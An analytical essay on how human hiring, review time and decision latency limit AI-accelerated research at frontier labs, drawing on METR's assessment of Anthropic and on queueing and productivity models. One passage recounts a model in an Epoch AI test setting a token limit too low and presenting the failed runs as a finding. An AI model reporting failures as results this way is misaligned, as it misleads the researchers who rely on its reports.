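The quickest way for a lab to add researchers is to hire them from a rival, because they already know how to train large models and need to learn only the new employer's systems. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between seven frontier labs from January 2025 to late August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, including 13 in June 2025, when Meta hired all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office.

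Hiring researchers from other frontier labs doesn't increase the number of people in frontier research. It may briefly reduce the total work done, because the old team loses someone who knew its code and the new team has to explain its own. A lab racing its rivals may not mind, but estimates of how fast the whole field can advance should exclude these hires, which account for much of the recruiting that makes headlines.

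Hiring from the rest of the technology industry adds people to the field. Palazzolo notes that many of OpenAI's technical staff used to work at companies with large machine-learning units, such as Google, Nvidia and Meta. Some of them were already doing frontier research, but an engineer who used to improve ad rankings is a new addition.

Buying a company brings in a team whose members already know how to work together, but these teams tend to be small. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, in March 2024, it gained fewer than a hundred people. They had already been building large models, so the deal added no one to the field. A merger of two frontier labs would immediately nearly double the research staff at one company, but it wouldn't add anyone to the field either.

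A doctorate takes about five years, so a student who starts one because of today's salaries will finish in the early 2030s. To grow faster, labs have to hire people who are already experts in something else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2024 that the company had focused on senior hires from top companies and on "theoretical physicists who learn fast", according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research service.

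In the fall of 2026 Anthropic opened a paid residency of six weeks to six months for professors in quantitative fields, technical founders and senior engineers. Applicants need no background in machine learning. The company explains its search outside the field by arguing that, as models improve, the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters most in research, and that senior people in other sciences often have that ability already.

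If Anthropic is right, automation enlarges the pool of people it can hire from. A physicist with twenty years of experience choosing experiments used to be of little use to an AI lab before learning to write training code. With agents writing the code, the physicist can start on the remaining work much sooner. It is unclear how well the physicist's judgment would carry over to machine learning, because knowing which experiment is worth running depends partly on having seen many similar ones fail, and the physicist's experience is with physics experiments.

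Anthropic points to its earlier fellowship as evidence that newcomers can contribute quickly. Fellows worked on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output, and on Petri, a tool for auditing models. Those are real contributions, but they don't show what share of fellows achieved something comparable. The residency's application deadline was November 22, 2026, so it has no results yet.

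Program schedules also slow hiring. Most structured programs for outsiders admit people once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). By October 2026, many of the groups due to start that winter were already full. A lab that ran its own program could change the dates, but it would still have to find and interview the candidates.

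Immigration can take longer still. The H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, has a yearly quota for companies. The government holds a lottery in March, and winners can start in October, so a lab that finds the right person in Germany in May may wait 17 months. It can try for a visa reserved for people of extraordinary ability, or employ the person abroad. Anthropic accepts residency applications in Britain, but its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, an advertisement for a four-month fellowship for philosophers, economists and lawyers, requires applicants to have permission to work in the United States already. Waiting for a visa would make little sense for a program that short. TrueUp lists only 125 H-1B sponsorships by OpenAI in 2025.

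### More money can mean higher pay instead of more researchers

When labs compete for the same people, a bigger budget may mostly raise those people's pay. Economist Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) examines a similar effect in government research funding. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists changes little in the short run. Using US survey data on incomes, Goolsbee found that scientists' pay rose significantly when the government spent more on research, and rose most in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Studies that treated all the extra money as extra research had therefore overstated its effect, possibly by 30 to 50%.

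If the frontier labs together spent 50% more on researchers and average pay rose by 25%, they could employ only 20% more people.

Goolsbee's finding probably applies less strongly to one lab than to a whole country. Anthropic can outbid a university or a bank, and the frontier labs together employ only a small share of the world's physicists and engineers. So if AI research can use people from many fields, higher pay should attract a good number of them. The finding should apply much more strongly to the few hundred or few thousand people who have already led work on large models, because higher pay can't increase their number this year.

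### What new people cost the experienced ones

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This became known as Brooks's law. Newcomers need training, which takes time from the people already doing the work. Someone also has to divide the work again, and each person has more colleagues to coordinate with. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 20 has 190.

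A lab can avoid most of those 190 conversations by splitting the team in two, if the work can also be split. Small experiments can be divided this way, but the core training run is closer to the kind of project Brooks described.

Hiring slows a lab's work at first if new researchers take up more of their experienced colleagues' time than their own work makes up for. Take a lab with 100 experienced researchers that hires 100 new ones. If each newcomer does half as much as an experienced researcher and takes up a tenth of an experienced researcher's time, the lab has the equivalent of 140 experienced researchers. If each newcomer does only a fifth as much and takes up a quarter of an experienced researcher's time, it has the equivalent of only 95.

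A lab that keeps doubling always has many new people on its staff. If it doubles every eight and a half months and nobody leaves, 39% of the staff have been there for less than six months. With the milder numbers above for everyone's first six months, 100 people do the work of about 77 experienced ones. The loss stays at 23% as long as the lab grows at the same rate, so it lowers the amount of research the lab does at any time but not how fast that amount grows.

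The mentors are also hard to spare. Each resident regularly meets one-on-one with a mentor from Anthropic, and the possible mentors include the heads of its Alignment Science and Alignment Stress-Testing teams. These people presumably make many of the decisions that agents can't yet make. If one of them spent two hours a week with each of four residents, mentoring would take up a fifth of a 40-hour week.

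Anthropic seems to have run into the quality problem already. In the same November 2024 remarks, Amodei said that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed its hiring. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said. The slowdown evidently didn't last, given the company's headcount two years later. Perhaps Anthropic became better at absorbing people, or perhaps it needed salespeople badly enough to accept the risk to quality.

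### Hiring against the speed of a takeoff

Under fixed proportions, doubling the number of equally capable researchers doubles the ceiling on research output, and so does halving the share of work left to people. Staff growth can therefore be compared directly with progress in automation.

The share of work that Claude led at Anthropic rose to 26% between February and August 2026. If all of that work counts as automated, the increase raised the ceiling on Anthropic's research by about a third. Over the same six months, a staff that doubles every eight and a half months would have grown by 63%, and one that doubles every 17 months by 28%. On this rough measure, hiring raised the ceiling about as much as automation did, and possibly more.

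This comparison will change if automation goes much further, because each doubling of the ceiling takes a smaller increase in the automated share than the one before, while each doubling of the staff takes twice as many new people.

The comparison also depends on how much time is left. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period when AI research speeds up sharply because AI does more and more of it. The table shows how much hiring would shorten a piece of research, compared with the time it would take if the staff stayed the same size. It assumes that output is proportional to the number of people and that new hires are as productive as existing staff.

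| With a constant staff | Staff doubling every 8.5 months | Staff doubling every 17 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 3.5 months | 3.7 months |
| 12 months | 8.4 months | 9.8 months |
| 48 months | 20 months | 27 months |

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to take about four months to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Even the faster rate of hiring would shorten that by only about two weeks, because the staff would grow by about 39% in that time and most of the new people would arrive too late to do much. Hiring could save more than two years on work that would otherwise take four.

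In either case, labs are adding agents and chips faster than people. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts growth in spending on computing power at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, while headcount that doubles every eight and a half months grows about 2.7x a year. If OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents kept doubling every month, it would grow 16-fold in four months.

A fast takeoff could still begin after a long period of ordinary growth. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after Anthropic's latest employee count. If Anthropic's headcount kept doubling at its recent pace until then, it would reach about 23,000. That exact figure is unlikely, but a lab could enter a takeoff with several times the research staff it has today.

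### What could change the rate

A lab may decide to hire fewer people at the most critical time, for example to protect its secrets. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* cites the Financial Times's calculation that OpenAI would need to hire about 12 people a day to reach 8,000 employees. A company that believed it was months ahead of its rivals might not want to share its methods with that many new people. It could keep new hires off its most sensitive projects, but those are probably the projects that need them most.

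If the government required security clearances, the delay would be longer. A Top Secret clearance commonly takes months, so someone who applied at the start of a short takeoff might not receive it until the takeoff was over. The requirement could even shrink the research staff, because labs employ many people who aren't US citizens, and they generally can't get a clearance.

As with internal moves, the average ability of new hires may fall if labs hire the best candidates first. Any such decline will come sooner when labs compete for candidates than when one lab hires alone.

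AI counteracts this by shortening training, since newcomers can ask agents many of their questions. In the growing lab described above, cutting the training period from six months to two would raise the output of 100 people from the equivalent of 77 experienced researchers to 91. This equals the gain from hiring 18% more people, without the visas or interviews. The gain comes only once, though, and is smaller where newcomers have to learn judgment.

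Labs could also hire researchers before they need them. Anthropic's accounts suggest an average cost of about $1.2 million a year per employee, as estimated earlier, so a thousand more researchers would cost about $1.2 billion a year. Experienced researchers may well cost several times that, but the total would still be much less than the nearly $40 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was spending on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A lab that expects a short takeoff could easily afford to hire a thousand researchers one year early and let them learn on less urgent work, but finding that many whose judgment it trusts would be much harder.

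## How human thinking speed and waiting for decisions slow research

A lab that doubles its research staff can run twice as many projects, but each project may take as long as before. Suppose a project has 20 experiments, and the team must understand each result before choosing the next experiment. If each experiment takes ten hours, including the time spent choosing the next one, the project takes 200 hours, and adding a hundred researchers wouldn't shorten it much.

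People can therefore slow research in two ways. A shortage of human hours limits how much work a lab can do at once, and slow decisions limit how fast any one line of work moves. The formulas in the earlier sections cover only the shortage of hours.

### The parts of a research loop

Each round of such a project has five steps. Agents write the code, chips run it, and the result waits for a person, who reads it and decides what to try next. The time spent waiting, reading and deciding is the decision latency, the delay that a human decision adds to the work.

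In a hypothetical experiment that needs almost no computing time, agents work for six hours. The result then waits three hours while the researcher is in meetings or busy with other projects. The researcher spends 40 minutes reading it and 20 minutes deciding what to do next, so the full loop takes ten hours. If the agents were ten times faster, their work would take 36 minutes and the loop would take 4.6 hours, a speedup of about 2.2x. Even infinitely fast agents would speed up the loop by only 2.5x, because the other four hours would remain.

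Once the agents are faster, decision latency takes up 87% of each loop, even though the researcher works for only one hour of it. Counting only working hours would therefore make human labor look like a minor input.

Most of that latency is waiting, which a lab can reduce without anyone thinking faster. If the researcher looked at the result within half an hour, the faster loop would take 2.1 hours, a 4.8x speedup over the original. Extra staff can shorten the wait, because someone with fewer projects can respond sooner. They help much less with the hour of reading and deciding, because two people who read the same report don't finish it in half the time.

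OpenAI has already cut some waiting, because researchers with a broken experiment now often ask an agent instead of a colleague.

Computing time limits the gain from faster agents. If an experiment includes a five-hour training run, making the agents ten times faster shortens it from 15 hours to 9.6, a speedup of only 1.6x. If the run takes three months, a four-hour wait for a decision hardly matters. Slow decisions delay research most in long series of small, quick experiments.

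### Nights and weekends

Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, while a person with standard hours works 40. If a result is equally likely to arrive at any time, it waits about 15 hours on average for the researcher to be at work. Weekends account for four fifths of that wait.

Faster agents bring a smaller gain if slow agents can already do much of their work while the researcher is away. Suppose the six hours of agent work can run at night, but the four hours of waiting and deciding have to fall within the working day. Slow agents then complete five loops a week. They start in the early afternoon and finish in the evening, and the researcher makes the next decision by lunchtime the following day. Agents ten times as fast complete nearly nine loops, a gain of about 1.7x instead of 2.2x. However fast agents become, the week has room for only ten loops.

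When agents work overnight, their mistakes can also continue until someone is awake to catch them. Tunguz, an investor who compares agents to a second and third factory shift, describes engineers sorting out what went wrong while they slept. A lab could keep someone on duty around the clock, for example with offices in California, London and Singapore. But each person would have to start their shift by learning what the previous one knew, and the lab would need people with good judgment in all three offices.

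### One person and many agents

When one researcher directs several agents, their results also have to wait for each other. Suppose each agent works for an hour on average and then needs ten minutes of the researcher's attention before it can continue. A standard queueing model, in which both times vary at random, gives these numbers:

| Agents per researcher | Share of the researcher's time they take | Average wait in the queue | Results handled in eight hours |
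| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14% | none | 7 |
| 4 | 53% | 5 minutes | 25 |
| 8 | 88% | 21 minutes | 42 |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 90 minutes | 48 |

Results start to queue long before the researcher is fully busy, because several agents sometimes finish at about the same time. Going from eight to 16 agents produces only 14% more results but more than quadruples the wait. This researcher can handle at most 48 results a day, however many agents are running.

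OpenAI measured 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in August 2026, and an average of 5.7 per researcher in October. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the August figure equals 24.8 hours of running time. That would mean about three agents running at any moment if they ran only during the researcher's eight hours, or about one if they ran evenly through day and night. For October, it would be nearly six or about two.

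Those averages would put a typical researcher in the upper half of the table, where queues are short. Peaks are higher, at four or more agents for most researchers in October, but OpenAI's counts include subagents, which normally report back to the agent that started them. Four running agents may therefore need only as much human attention as one. Estimating the queue would require knowing how many agents report directly to the researcher and how long they can work before they need an answer.

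Running time is also a poor measure of research output because it can fall when agents improve. If agents did the same work ten times faster, the 5.7 workdays would shrink to 0.57, although the lab would get just as much done. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless described the August figure as more than three days of research output for each human day.

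### How fast people read and decide

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people process about ten bits of information per second in a wide range of tasks. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For example, a very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist's rate at about ten bits per second.

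Finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One champion took in the 65 bits of the cube's arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. The senses collect about a billion bits per second, so nearly all of what reaches the eyes and ears has no effect on what a person does.

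The estimate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where hitting a different key counts but hitting the same key slightly harder doesn't. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in a New York Times article (Zimmer, 2024) that this leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a vastly higher rate. But Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter in research.

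Ten bits per second is only a rough figure, even for the tasks in Zheng and Meister's table. The table gives about 5 bits per second for choosing quickly between responses, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. The figure also can't be used to predict how long a research decision takes. Choosing one of 1,000 equally promising experiments conveys about ten bits, so at ten bits per second it would take one second. In practice it may take days, because most of the time goes into finding out which experiments are promising.

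The estimate is more useful as evidence that better equipment won't make people much faster. Zheng and Meister predict that even a direct brain-computer link would carry only about ten bits per second, and that a telephone would do just as well.

Reading agents' reports can take up a large part of a researcher's day. At 240 words a minute, reading 2,000-word reports from ten agents takes 83 minutes, though the agents could write them all in parallel in a few minutes. *Artificial Stupidity* describes Hick's law, which says that the time needed to choose grows in proportion to the uncertainty among the options. Going from eight equally likely options to 16 therefore adds the same amount of time as going from four to eight. The law comes from simple laboratory tasks, so it may not apply to research. Even if it does, the researcher has to read all 16 proposals, which takes twice as long as reading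 eight.

People also can't read one report while thinking about another. When two tasks compete, the second has to wait briefly for the first, a delay psychologists call the psychological refractory period. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel.

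In laboratory experiments, switching tasks delays people by a fraction of a second, but a researcher who returns to a project also has to remember what the team has tried and why. If that takes five minutes each time, 20 switches a day take an hour and 40 minutes, more than a fifth of an eight-hour day.

### Experiments without a person in the loop

Experiments can run without waiting for a person if a computer can judge the results. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a small program called autoresearch. It lets an agent edit the code that trains a small language model, train the model for five minutes, and measure how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise, then tries another. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight.

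Karpathy left an agent working in this way for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to train a somewhat larger model to the level of GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours. If a person had spent four working hours on each of the 700 results, the series would have taken 350 working days.

Karpathy still set up the experiment by choosing the model, the score and the five-minute limit, then checked that the improvements carried over to the larger model. It is also much harder to write a score for a question such as whether a surprising result is worth a month of a team's time.

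METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined progress over time on seven optimization problems, including a public competition to train nanoGPT, another small language model, as quickly as possible. AI contributed to some of the nanoGPT records, but the pace of improvement hadn't clearly changed. METR did find clear changes in mathematics and in the discovery of security flaws. Results in those fields can often be checked automatically, but so can nanoGPT results, so automatic checking evidently isn't enough to speed up a field. Agents may have found improvements that people would have found at about the same time, or the easy improvements may be running out.

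### Shortening the wait and what it costs

When decisions still need a person, researchers can save time by making them in batches. Suppose 12 results arrive during a day, each takes ten minutes to judge, and each switch from other work takes five. Handling every result as it arrives takes three hours. Handling them in two sittings takes two hours and ten minutes, provided the results in each sitting belong to the same project, but each result waits about two hours longer on average. That delay is worth accepting when a lab is short of human hours, except on a project that everybody else is waiting for.

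A lab can also let agents make some decisions within limits. In the faster loop above, if agents make three of every four decisions instantly, the average loop falls from 4.6 hours to 1.6. This is a larger speedup than the lab got from making the agents ten times faster.

The drawback is that mistakes can build on each other. If an agent chooses badly one time in ten and makes three choices between reviews, there is a 27% chance of at least one bad choice, and all the work after it may be useless. It therefore makes sense to delegate decisions that are cheap and easy to reverse. An agent might start any run below a certain cost but have to ask before changing data that other teams use. In Anthropic's example of the broken pipeline, Claude repaired and tested the pipeline alone and asked an engineer only about deployment. The Rundown AI adds that teams need to make clear who reviews results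 and approves changes. Otherwise, a request could wait for hours because two people each expect the other to answer. Some decisions will stay with people anyway because labs reserve them by policy.

Agents could also keep working while they wait, by running the experiments for several options before the researcher has chosen one. Suppose each decision is between two options, and the researcher is away for three hours. The agents finish the first experiment, then run both possible second experiments and all four possible third ones. When the researcher returns, the results needed for each decision are ready, so the researcher can make three decisions in a row, which takes three hours. The three rounds take 6.6 hours instead of 13.8.

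This takes seven experiments instead of three, or 21 if each decision has four options. The number rises very quickly with the length of the absence. A 16-hour night is long enough for 26 rounds, and following both options at every decision would take tens of millions of experiments. A lab can therefore look only a few steps ahead unless agents can guess well which option the researcher would choose, and if their guesses are nearly always right, the lab might as well let them decide.

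In the faster loop, AI summaries that cut reading from 40 minutes to ten save only half an hour out of 4.6 hours. The benefit is much larger for someone with many agents, because spending less time on each result shortens the queue for all of them. If each result needs five minutes of attention instead of ten, the average wait with eight agents drops from 21 minutes to about four.

But a summary can leave out a detail that would have changed the decision. When GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low in Epoch AI's test and presented the failed runs as a finding, a faithful summary of its report would have repeated the mistake. To catch it, the researcher would have needed to see the settings or a few of the empty answers. A second model could check the raw data for such problems, but it may miss the same errors as the first, so people would still have to read some results in full. They could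 read a random sample, plus every result where an error would have serious consequences.

### Why more parallel work doesn't replace faster steps

The resources needed to follow every branch are one example of a more general limit on parallel research. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard models of research overestimate what a very large number of researchers can do at once. In those models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are.

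Trammell's counterexample is the task of making a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes. The engineers have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times, and each round depends on the one before.

A lab can't avoid these delays by trying everything at once, however many chips it has. Trammell imagines a model with ten trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), each of which can take only two values. There would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, and storing them all would require a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Research works because each result rules out most of the remaining possibilities, and researchers have to wait for a result before they can use it.

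Trammell sees two obstacles to running AI research in parallel: serial depth and coordination. Experiments have serial depth because some computations must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. Coordination is an obstacle because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things worth doing, learn from each other's results and fit their work together.

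Agents have advantages in coordination. New copies can start with everything an existing one knows, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs directly. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The technology for dividing up research can improve. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many agents work on a single project. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research labor and other inputs, a software intelligence explosion could happen as the standard models predict. If it improves more slowly than those inputs but faster than the rest of the field's technology, the explosion would still happen, but later. If it improves just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise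 the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks that a lack of research inputs has usually been the more important limit, so the difficulty of dividing up research may become serious only after agents are extremely plentiful.

Trammell's argument is about research done entirely by machines, so some of the delay in sequential work would remain even if people were no longer involved. While people are involved, their decisions make the sequence longer. The branching example suggests that running extra experiments in advance is a poor way to make up for this, because each additional step ahead with two options roughly doubles the number of experiments.

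A lab could measure how many research questions need long sequences of steps. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training nanoGPT more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. The lab could then repeat the test with a person approving each round, after ten minutes for some groups and four hours for others, to measure how much extra agent labor makes up for a slow decision.

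## What measured speedups show about the human limit

If human hours hold back AI research, agents should speed up individual tasks much more than they speed up research as a whole. Figures from Anthropic fit that pattern. In the spring of 2026 its engineers were producing eight times as much code as they did before agents, while its models have been improving only about twice as fast as before. But a shortage of chips or a lot of useless code would also produce such a gap. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its counts of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

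### Eight times as much code

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat for the company's first four years. Anthropic reports that it began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to copy, and reached eight times the old level in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the rise came in 2026. METR researcher Kwa (2026) puts output at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

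Anthropic warns that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value. The figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the past year, so a few people with many agents could account for much of the increase.

Human review of the extra code soon became a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Claude now reads every proposed code change before it is merged. Anthropic estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so human reviewers still have many bugs to find.

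### How much research the code is worth

Kwa calculates how much more research each person gets done if they produce 8x as much code. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before agents, that they divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, and that AI doesn't help with the rest of their work. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, output per researcher rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

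The answer hardly depends on the elasticity. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers have little use for extra code. They would produce 8x as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free nearly all their coding time for other work. If the two substitute easily, researchers would choose to spend more time coding, and a much smaller speedup per hour would explain the same 8x. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to 8x, so the elasticity would matter more for a much larger or smaller increase.

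The first four columns below are Kwa's. The last applies the earlier formula for full redeployment, with half the work automated.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup per hour | Time still spent coding | Output per researcher | Ceiling with unlimited code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | impossible | – | – | 2x |
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.6x | 2.7x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x | 4x |
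| 0.7 | 12.5x | 32% | 2.8x | 10x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x | none |

A lab with an elasticity of 0.3 and one with an elasticity of 1 would look almost the same today. But the first would have nearly reached its ceiling, while the second could keep speeding up as long as it got more code. So even if Kwa's estimate of current output is right, it gives little idea of how much human hours will limit research later.

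How researchers spend their time could distinguish between the two cases. At an elasticity of 0.3, they would spend less than an hour and a half of a 40-hour week coding, which Kwa finds implausibly low. Kwa also doubts that coding has become more than 23 times as fast per hour, and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. Tadepalli's value of 0.61 is above that minimum, and would mean that coding is about 16 times as fast and takes a quarter of researchers' time.

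That lower bound depends on what counts as coding. One Anthropic employee said in the spring that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Such a person may still code for much of the week if instructing agents and reading their code counts. But if only typing counts, the share of their week spent coding is zero, and we can learn nothing about the elasticity from the comparison.

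### Whether fixed proportions could produce so much code

If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output should not have reached 8x. By the earlier formula, if agents took over all the coding, researchers could at most double the other half of the work. That would require only twice as much code, so three quarters of what Anthropic's engineers now produce would be surplus. Fixed proportions can therefore hold only if researchers are wasting effort or the code is no longer the same kind of product.

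Both have some support. AI tends to write longer code. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers who did some tasks with AI and some without wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by Kwa's middle value of 1.83 would reduce the 8x to 4.4x.

Some of the remaining code does something new that barely matters. Kwa's colleagues at METR have had agents diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redo all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. People may also write more code than they need because writing it with agents is fun. If half of the 4.4x is code like this, the remaining 2.2x is close to what fixed proportions allow.

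Nate Rush, who also works at METR, raises a similar objection. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the true increase is around 2.5x. Output per researcher would then be up by about 1.6x, even at an elasticity of 1.

Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the climb to 8x, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier. This is a good answer about the code's length but a weaker one about its value, because as code becomes easier to produce, people will ask for more things that were once too trivial to build.

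Kwa also adjusts for code that agents speed up less because mistakes in it are more serious. If such code took half of all coding time before agents, then in one version of the model, agents make it 2.8 times as fast to write and the low-stakes half 23 times as fast, and output per researcher rises 2.5x. Across the mixes Kwa considers plausible, the gain is 2.3x to 2.7x, or 1.8x to 2.1x if the code is also 1.83 times as long. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5x. This could still be too high for research, because Anthropic's codebase includes its commercial products, and engineers working on those may have gained more than the researchers.

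### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the diagrams and dashboards. Anthropic finds this estimate plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

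In Kwa's model with an elasticity of 1, producing 8x as much code raises a researcher's overall output only 2.8x. To reach 4x, AI would also have to double their output on everything else. It may well have done so for writing up results, but that seems less likely for choosing what to do next. When Anthropic repeated its test of research judgment on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time.

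People are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. The developers had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff and used much weaker models. But METR has found the trial difficult to repeat because developers are too reluctant to work without AI.

A human limit would itself make people's estimates of their own speedup too high. When asked how much faster they work, people will probably think more about the tasks that used to fill their days, which agents now finish in minutes, than about the tasks that fill their days now. And if ten engineers each work four times as fast but send their code to the same reviewer, the team doesn't finish four times as much.

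In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticized an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still accepted the report's conclusion, because of other evidence about the model that had appeared since its release. According to METR, the survey was one of several pieces of evidence that Anthropic summarized without publishing.

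Polling 130 people resolves the complaint about sample size but not the one about calibration, because asking more people won't correct a mistake that most of them make.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The speed at which models improve is a better test because it reflects everything that goes into research, including the parts nobody has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures this speed at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

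METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the data. It falls to 1.4x when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models around twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

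Few outsiders had expected a speedup that large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone who saw only the released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to believe.

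METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress around 1.7 times as fast. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the part of the assessment that bears most directly on the human limit, and without it readers can't tell whether METR studied how senior researchers spend their hours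 or looked mainly at chips and data.

Anthropic's estimates have been rising toward METR's. In April, Anthropic described AI's effect as well short of a doubling and concentrated in engineering. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the August report had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

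### Why clearly defined tasks may be a special case

Benchmark tasks have a clear goal and usually an answer that a program can check. A lab can train models on such tasks with automatic grading, so improving at them probably takes less human judgment than any other kind of progress. The Rundown AI cautions that the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

People stay necessary as long as agents are bad at choosing questions and recognizing dead ends, and the index provides little information about those skills. Those skills could be improving at the old rate while the index rises twice as fast. If so, Anthropic would be speeding up mostly in the areas where human hours were least scarce, and METR's figure would be a poor guide to when agents can take over the rest of the work.

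### Working back from progress to people

Doubling progress may require far more than doubling what researchers get done. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

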